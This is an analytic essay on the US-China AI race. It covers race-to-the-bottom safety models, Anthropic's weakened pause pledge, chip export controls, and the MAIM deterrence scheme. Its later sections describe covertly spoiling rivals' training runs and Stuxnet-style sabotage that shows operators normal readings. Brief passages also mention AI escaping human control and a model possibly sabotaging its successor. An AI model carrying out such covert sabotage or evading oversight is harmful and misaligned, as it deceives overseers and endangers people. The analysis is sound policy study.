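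Meta reportedly assembled teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600bn in market value because investors thought AI might need fewer chips than they had expected. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

In Washington, R1 mainly strengthened the case for policies people already wanted. Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's executive order on AI safety, and he did so on the day R1 came out. David Sacks, his AI adviser, then cited R1 as evidence that this was the right decision. In its comments on the government's forthcoming Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for measures ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

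The Wall Street Journal's reporters thought R1 had sharply intensified American competition. It probably did affect companies, but the government has since acted less consistently. It has repeatedly loosened chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race.

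### Europe's reactions

Europe has reacted more to the United States than to China. Macron called the €109bn France's equivalent of Stargate, which is very clear evidence of a response. The European Commission's promise two months later to make Europe a "global leader" is weaker evidence. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, counts it among the signs that policymakers worldwide now treat AI as a contest, but governments also promise leadership in industries where they have no military rival. Europe's reaction to the American cut-off of June 2026 is clearer evidence than the Commission's promise, because European officials complained about the order itself and began looking for ways around it.

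DeepSeek caused less strategic alarm in Europe. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app within days, over privacy. The Dutch limits on selling chipmaking machines to China were largely Washington's idea, so Europe can add to the pressure on Beijing without greatly fearing China itself. Europe is not a full participant in the spiral, because there is little sign that either superpower has sped up in response to anything Europe did.

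### Was the race talked into being?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win." Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Americans largely constructed the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence, but he does not deny that some kind of race exists. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using fear of a Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

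There is good evidence that companies have used the story this way. In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to please the Chinese government. In 2024, opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". All three cases appear in the publication Transformer, whose main funder also supported research groups that helped shape Biden's approach to China.

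Officials and commentators can also believe the story without a financial reason to. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) finds that the Cold War comparison comes largely from "securitisation", which means treating a subject as a matter of national security. People who see every civilian advance as a possible weapon will see even a rival's better translation software as a threat.

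A mistaken belief in a race could eventually start one, the self-fulfilling prophecy that Triolo warned about. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition". They argue that talk of a race creates a security dilemma, which then sustains itself because each side's spending gives the other more evidence of a race.

In July 2025, just as Washington published its Action Plan, Sacks heard a Chinese participant at the World AI Conference in Shanghai say that the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it suggests how American language might influence Chinese policy.

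The main reply is that the investment is real, however it began. Even *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a critical account of the excitement about AGI, treats the $500bn Stargate project as a case of hype turning into industrial infrastructure. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already concluded, with regret, that an AI race was long established in practice. The chip controls are also real, and Chinese companies face the resulting shortage whether or not they believe there is a race.

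American spending on AI is good evidence of commercial rivalry but much weaker evidence of a reaction to China. Microsoft has invested $13bn in OpenAI, and it would want to beat Google even if China had no AI industry. The Chinese company Zhipu, which also says it wants AGI, raised only about $2bn in its funding rounds and stock-market listing.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that American companies and officials exaggerated China's interest in AGI, but the danger might not disappear if they stopped. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that a spiral can sustain itself once it has started. The race could therefore be real in 2026 even if it was fictional in 2017, and the exchange over chips suggests that this has partly happened.

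### Is it an arms race?

In a Democratic presidential debate in December 2019, Andrew Yang said that America was potentially losing an "AI arms race" to China (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more roughly comparable countries increase their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time and because of each other. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race, according to Wallace, it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by as much as 25%.

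Spending on AI does not meet this test. The US Defense Department spent about $5bn on AI-related research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, roughly 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at about 1% and called the rivalry an "adoption competition", won by whichever military learns to use AI best.

The Pentagon's funding requests for AI grew from about $800m in 2021 to $1.8bn in 2024, according to Transformer. That is about 31% a year before adjusting for inflation, but the extra $1bn is tiny beside a total defence budget of over $700bn. The figures also depend heavily on what people count as AI, as the difference between $5bn in one year and $800m in the next shows.

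Private investment is far larger, but Scharre argues that including it would make the word "arms" less suitable, because most of it does not go into weapons. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* likewise points out that the leading companies are seeking profits, not building weapons. This distinction has become less clear since American forces began using Claude to help select targets in Iran, although most customers for these models are not soldiers.

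The case for reciprocity is stronger. Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable powers whose defence policies depend heavily on each other, and over chips each side was clearly responding to the other. But Wallace excluded build-ups with domestic causes, and many of the moves since 2016 had such causes. Europe does not meet the reciprocity condition, since neither superpower is arming against it.

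An arms race is also easier to recognise when the weapons can be counted. Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships before 1914, but there is no agreed unit for military AI. CEPA warns that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story about who is ahead. Scharre's spending figures are also limited, because a military build-up that consisted mostly of better software might hardly appear in them.

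Scharre's article is also five years old, and armies have since used AI in several wars. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think arms race dynamics are already observable, because these wars let armies test AI and learn from the results. They report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange such knowledge. They do not apply a spending threshold, so their claim is compatible with Scharre's, since armies could be copying one another's AI quickly without spending much on it.

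"Arms race" is therefore a reasonable description of some military uses of AI, but a poor one of the competition over frontier models as a whole. That competition is mostly a commercial race between American companies, although there is also a security dilemma between Washington and Beijing. The label would fit much better if both governments began paying for the largest training runs from their defence budgets, and those budgets grew by more than 10% a year as a result.

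## How competition cuts into safety

A race could end in disaster without any state attacking another. A developer with a rival close behind may skip some tests of its AI to save time, and the rival may then do the same. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended their work. In their model, the chance of disaster can be high even though every team would prefer to avoid one. The evidence that companies and governments behave this way is mixed.

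### The model

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety is s, the AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

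A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. For example, an American with an e of 1 would consider Beijing controlling AI as bad as AI escaping human control.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams will usually be too far apart for this to change who wins, but if μ is 0.5, it easily can.

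Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know about one another.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 1. The follower could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would prefer this to letting the leader win, because it would have almost a 20% chance of building a safe AI itself and places no value on the leader's success.

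The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3. At that level, the follower cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

In general, if the gap between the best two teams is Δ, the leader's safety is

Δ/e,

or 1 if that is smaller. If e were 0.5 in the example, the leader could choose a safety of 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to go below 0.3, and it can already get 0.3 by letting the leader win. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

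To find the risk before anyone knows how large the gap will be, we average over all the possible gaps. With two teams, and μ at least as large as e, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(3e) + (μ − e)³/(3eμ²).

If μ is 2 and e is 1, this comes to about 42%.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care, because they will probably win anyway. If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought this second case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

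The table gives the equilibrium in each case, with n for the number of teams, and the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | c/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, adding teams tends to bring the top two closer together. The average gap between them falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding teams makes each one less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But more teams can reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. If μ is 10 and e is 1, going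 from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

Enmity makes losing worse, so a follower will accept more danger to avoid it, and the leader has to match the threat.

Making teams' capabilities public can increase the risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. Once capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if their capabilities are close. But public information can reduce the risk of disaster when enmity and μ are both low. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public.

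These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for AI. In the model, the teams also cannot withdraw from the race or agree on common precautions, and safety always slows them down.

The formula Δ/e suggests that races between friendly competitors can be dangerous. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and it presumably minds their success less than China's. A gap (Δ) of 0.1 with an enmity (e) of 0.2 gives the same safety, 0.5, as a gap of 0.5 with an enmity of 1. Rivalry between two American companies could therefore cut into safety as much as rivalry with China.

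### When the leader can still lose

In reality a weaker team sometimes wins by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for this by adding a number m, called decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's has a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 10.

When m is low, cutting corners gains a team very little, so teams are careful. As m rises, they take more risks, and public information goes from helpful to harmful. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, this change happens when m is about 6.

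States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find that they are far apart, but if they find that they are nearly level, both cut their precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans were confident enough to forecast when they would have a bomb, and they spent far more on building it. They went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. This is rather weak evidence of carelessness, since the physicists had calculated that ignition was improbable.

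The missile gap has been used as an example of secrecy doing harm. If the Soviet Union had credibly shown how few missiles it had, the argument goes, it might have prevented a dangerous American build-up. However, the build-up continued after the United States learned that the gap did not exist, so information might not have been enough.

Governments can already see roughly how far apart the leading models are from public tests by groups such as Epoch AI and CAISI. If AI progress is steady and a lead of a few months matters little, these tests should make the race safer. If people expect an intelligence explosion, the same tests could encourage two close rivals to cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress alone can raise the risk.

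They also considered races in which the loser can cause a disaster too. Each state is then less careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but is still exposed to the other's mistakes. AI seems to fit this case, since a dangerous model could escape from the second-best laboratory as well as the best.

### The race as an argument against rules

A government could require the same precautions of all its companies, which would stop them from undercutting one another. Abiri argues that governments have instead used the race as a reason to regulate less. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk.

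Some American politicians and AI companies have cited competition with China or national security to argue against AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Its supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without it. Google and OpenAI wanted Washington to shield them from state rules, which OpenAI said could undermine national security.

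These documents show that competition was the public argument for deregulation, but not that it was the cause. Technology companies would want fewer rules even if China had no AI industry, and some politicians oppose regulation of almost anything. Abiri himself says the belief persists because it serves powerful interests.

Abiri also doubts that rules slow companies down much. Firms that tested financial products under a British regulator's supervision got approval 40% faster than usual. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. But both figures compare one form of regulation with another, and a company that needed no approval would be faster still. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act added over $50bn a year to American banks' costs.

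His other main argument is that leads in AI last only months, so it makes little sense to give up safety for one. That may be good advice to a government, but short leads may also explain why governments and companies are tempted to ignore it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader cuts its precautions because its rivals are close behind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best documentary evidence of competition weakening a safety commitment comes from Anthropic. In the original 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It would no longer stop work on a model it considered dangerous if a competitor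 had already released one that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a "collective action problem". It argues that if it paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

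In this case Anthropic itself named competition as the cause, but it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to an expectation. It also cited the lack of agreement on federal regulation, and a further reason was that it could not say in advance which tests would show that a model had become dangerous. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change notes that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

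Competition also gives a company a convenient explanation for retreating from its safety commitments, because it puts part of the blame on others. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other.

We can test the company's reasoning in the model, using the two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and an enmity of 1. If the leader promises complete safety whatever happens, its score falls to 0.5, and the follower can win with a safety of almost 0.7. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%.

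The answer changes if a third team has a capability of 1.1. When the leader makes its promise, the other two race each other, and the gap between them is only 0.1. The winner's safety is then 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

Anthropic's argument therefore depends on who would take its place. The argument is stronger if several less careful companies are close together behind Anthropic, and weaker if there is only one serious follower, which could also slow down a little if Anthropic did. The frontier in 2026 looks more like the first case, with OpenAI, Google and others close together.

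Anthropic kept some precautions that apply regardless of what its competitors do. It promised to maintain its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. On 30 November 2026 it also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic had the highest-scoring model at the time, and a team with a bigger lead can take more care without falling behind.

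Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but thinks companies can also compete to be safer. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but other laboratories did copy the idea of a scaling policy, and thezvi counts the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its successes. This kind of competition works best for precautions that recruits and customers can see.

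### Europe's delay

Competition is harder to blame for the EU's decision to postpone part of its AI Act. The postponed duties concern high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and were due to apply in August 2026. A law that took effect in July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

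When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. That reason would have applied even without foreign rivals. But the Commission also presented the proposal as part of a drive to cut red tape and make European firms more competitive. In April 2025 it had asked companies how to "minimise the potential compliance burden" of the Act, especially on smaller firms (Reuters, quoted in Abiri).

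The documents show that economic competition was one cause of the delay, along with unfinished paperwork. They contain little evidence that Europe was hurrying towards the feared capability. The delay leaves in place the Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable models, so it matters more to someone rejected for a job by a faulty program than to anyone worried about superintelligence.

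It may not make Europe much more competitive either. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's technology gap mainly on its fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

### Rules passed during the race

Regulation can pass despite competition, as it did when California and New York adopted laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both require the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Both states acted even though the Trump administration wanted to limit state regulation, and California did so even though many of the companies are based there and pay a lot of tax to the state.

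But the laws require fairly little. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, the one that opponents warned would help China. The laws that passed mainly make companies write a safety plan and tell the public what is in it. A company can still choose a weak plan, so in terms of the model, the states have made safety easier to see without requiring a particular level of it.

China's rules go further in some ways. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a generative AI service to the public. Baidu had to delay its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it, according to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri cites. So American companies were wrong to suggest that their Chinese competitors faced no restrictions.

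These rules mostly govern content, however. A model must respect "core socialist values" to pass, but it could do so and still be capable of escaping human control. Beijing has also loosened the rules when it worried about growth or falling behind. The final 2023 version dropped the draft's general licensing requirement, and officials simplified approvals again in 2024. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. China has therefore kept control of political content while removing some of the delay in approvals.

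### Would anyone want an unsafe AI?

Another reply is that safety helps a competitor. An army has little use for a drone swarm that ignores orders, and a bank will not keep buying a model that deletes its records. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a similar explanation for why states have rarely used biological weapons, which can easily infect the side that releases them, though the Soviet Union still built such weapons.

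The model of Armstrong and colleagues already assumes that nobody wants an unsafe AI. The winner gets nothing if its AI causes a disaster, yet it still takes the risk because being careful would mean losing. This shared wish to avoid disaster keeps teams careful only if precautions also make a system more capable, and so help a team win. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, but spending three months checking whether it would sabotage its successor probably doesn't, at least not in a way that customers would notice.

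In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that commercial incentives can both encourage and undermine safety. They expect AI work to become so cheap that people who can check it will be scarce, and they think a company that can guarantee its results will have an advantage that is hard to copy, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. But they also expect companies to profit from using unchecked AI systems, because the companies keep the gains while much of the risk falls on others. They want companies to be legally liable for the harm these systems cause, so that careful firms do not lose out to reckless ones.

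Customers are therefore likely to punish failures that they can see and trace to the seller. A hospital will complain if a model misreads its scans. It has no particular reason to pay more for a model whose maker tested whether it could help someone design a pathogen, since the hospital is no more exposed to that danger than anyone else. Competition is most likely to cut into precautions against such shared dangers, which are also the precautions that matter most if the feared capability arrives.

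## Holding a rival back: chip controls, sabotage and preventive attack

A state that fears falling behind can slow its rival down as well as speed itself up. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022. Some strategists expect governments to sabotage each other's largest AI projects, and a frightened enough government might start a war. These measures differ greatly in cost and danger, but the motive is similar, because a rival that is about to become much stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will use its strength.

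### The commitment problem

Suppose the United States were close to building the feared capability and China was considering an attack to stop it. Washington could promise never to use the capability against China, and if Beijing believed this, both would avoid a war. But once the United States had the capability, nobody could hold it to the promise, and a later president might regard the promise as a mistake. This commitment problem can arise even if China trusts the present American government, because China has to worry about how a stronger America would behave later. Americans who expect China to overtake them have the same reason to doubt a Chinese promise.

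In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon worked out when a commitment problem leads to war. In his model, two states divide something valuable every year, such as control of a disputed region. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p₁, and a war in any later year with the higher probability p₂. War would do the declining state damage worth c, where 1 is the value of the whole prize for one year. The declining state values each year at δ times the year before.

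To keep the peace, the rising state can offer the whole prize this year, but next year it will demand as much as its new strength allows. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 1 and the rising state has a 40% chance of winning today. If that chance is about to rise to 70%, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks. If it is about to rise only to 45%, the left side is 0.005 and the two states can reach a deal. The damage from war matters little here because the state suffers it once, while the winner keeps the prize for ever.

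The formula stops working when the losses from war would be so great that the declining state could not credibly threaten to fight later. Its rival could then take the whole prize every year from next year on, leaving the declining state with only this year's prize, worth 1. Attacking now would give it a 60% chance of a prize worth 10 in total, an average of 6, minus its losses from the war. If those losses exceed 5, surrendering is better than attacking, however strong the rival is about to become. The losses from a nuclear war would almost certainly exceed the value of controlling any disputed region for five years. However, a government that expected a rival with superintelligence to destroy it, rather than just win every dispute, might accept much greater losses.

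A state can also spend far less than the cost of a war to keep p₂ down.

### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, as it recounts in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It has tightened them several times since, and President Trump has twice loosened them.

| Date | American move | What followed |
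|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the best AI chips and the equipment for making them | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, altered to fall just outside the limits |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to those chips | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | China bans exports of gallium and germanium to the United States the next day |
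| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would require licences worldwide | The Trump administration announces in May that it will withdraw the rule |
| April to August 2025 | Washington blocks the H20, then allows it in return for 15% of the revenue | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow the more powerful H200 in return for 25% | Beijing makes buyers seek its approval |
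| November 2026 | BIS restricts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Data centres already serving them have 90 days to get a licence |

In 2022 BIS limited both how fast chips could calculate and how fast they could exchange data with each other. Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections but kept the calculating speed of its best chip, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The next year BIS closed this loophole by basing its limits mainly on processing power. Nvidia then built the H20, which calculates slowly but has fast memory, so it is better for running models than for training them.

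The stated purpose of the controls has also widened, moving much closer to slowing a rising rival for its own sake. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the rules of 2022 and 2023 as limits on China's ability to buy advanced chips or make ones "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

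The Trump administration has been less consistent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended resuming H20 sales to China by saying that America should sell the country enough chips to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. This makes sense if the main danger is a Chinese chip industry that no longer depends on American technology, but much less sense if it is a Chinese laboratory with enough chips to build the feared capability.

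### The rule of November 2026

Before November, Chinese companies that could not legally buy American chips could rent time on them in third countries, including parts of South-East Asia (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this on 15 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

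The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It exempts recommendation systems used by shops and social media companies. The bureau also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that someone will pass them on, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements.

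A significant volume means more than 12 million units of processing performance, in one data centre or several linked ones, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, or about five months on 750 of those chips. A Chinese company could still train a model like V3 on rented chips without anyone needing a licence. But V3 came out in December 2024, and a frontier model now needs far more computing power.

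The new rule may be hard to enforce, because a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and a Chinese company can rent through intermediaries. BIS also used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, since the customer receives no chip or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A company challenging the rule in court could cite both the earlier advice and BIS's support for the bill.

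The government was divided as well. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the bureau had been proud of the rule, it probably would not have stressed that others wrote it.

BIS also used the rule to formally repeal the Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The repeal ended a planned control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington has therefore tightened controls on the chips that train a model while dropping a standing rule on exports of the model itself. It can still act against a particular model overnight, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

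### How China responds

China's most ambitious response is to make its own chips. Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia, partly because Chinese factories cannot buy the best lithography machines. The Netherlands has never let ASML send its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and since 2023 it has also restricted some older models. These restrictions are Europe's largest contribution to holding China back. Chinese factories pass each chip through older machines several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. The machine could produce the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government hoped for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

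Smuggling is a faster way for China to get AI chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary said several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of firms suspected of smuggling technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). A senator asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May. House Democrats have since demanded records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

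Chinese laboratories can also make up for missing chips by copying American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are Anthropic's own figures, but if they are roughly right, laboratories can still benefit cheaply from research done on American chips despite chip controls.

China's strongest counter-measure is to restrict exports of rare earths, which America needs for the magnets in car motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of these metals. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for some of them, and car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets. That October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to sell products containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese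 rare earths. The United States had long used the same method to stop foreign factories from supplying Huawei.

Three weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have applied its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. They have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Washington therefore cannot tighten its controls as far as it likes without risking shortages at home, at least until it has other sources of rare earths, which will take years.

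### Slower now, more independent later

Chinese companies' behavior suggests that the chip shortage hurts them, since they pay smugglers for chips, rent computing power abroad and complain about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

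The gap in total computing power is less convincing evidence. It is about as large as the gap in spending, so American companies would have far more computing power even without controls, though some Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. Chinese models are also still only months behind. So far the controls seem to have limited how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve more than the quality of their best models. Those limits would matter much more in an intelligence explosion.

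There is also good evidence that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better and came with familiar software. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no other supplier. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again, Beijing told companies not to buy it, presumably because it valued a protected market for Chinese chips more than a quick supply of American ones. But the controls on lithography machines and memory make it harder for Huawei to supply those customers.

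Whether this is a good trade for the United States depends largely on timing. As an invented example, suppose that without controls China would always have a quarter of America's computing power. With them, it would have a tenth until 2032 and half afterwards, because its own industry had grown. The controls would more than halve China's computing power relative to America's if the feared capability arrived in 2029, but double it if the capability arrived in 2040. This is why people who expect superintelligence soon tend to favour strict controls, while people who don't expect it soon worry more about losing the Chinese market.

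Frequent switching between restricting and allowing chip sales may combine the disadvantages of both policies. A Chinese company that has lost and regained access to American chips has a strong reason to prepare for the next ban, and can use the chips it gets in the meantime.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Chip controls are useful mainly to the leader, since China could not do much damage by refusing to sell AI chips to America. A follower that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first would need another way to slow it down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think the follower would turn to sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

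They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each superpower could wreck the other's attempt to build superintelligence, neither would gain by trying. They think this is already roughly the situation, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt.

A state that wanted to stop a rival could start by spying on its laboratories. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil a training run, so that the finished model performed poorly and its makers did not know why. If that failed, the state could openly attack the computers or the power stations that supply them, then strike the data centres with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the peace, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance what would lead them to take each step. They also want new data centres to be built far from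 cities, and enough openness for rivals to see that nobody is making a secret attempt. They consider AI research that runs without human researchers the most important warning sign.

The Stuxnet computer worm is a precedent for the quieter kind of sabotage. Around 2009 the worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. But Iran replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before.

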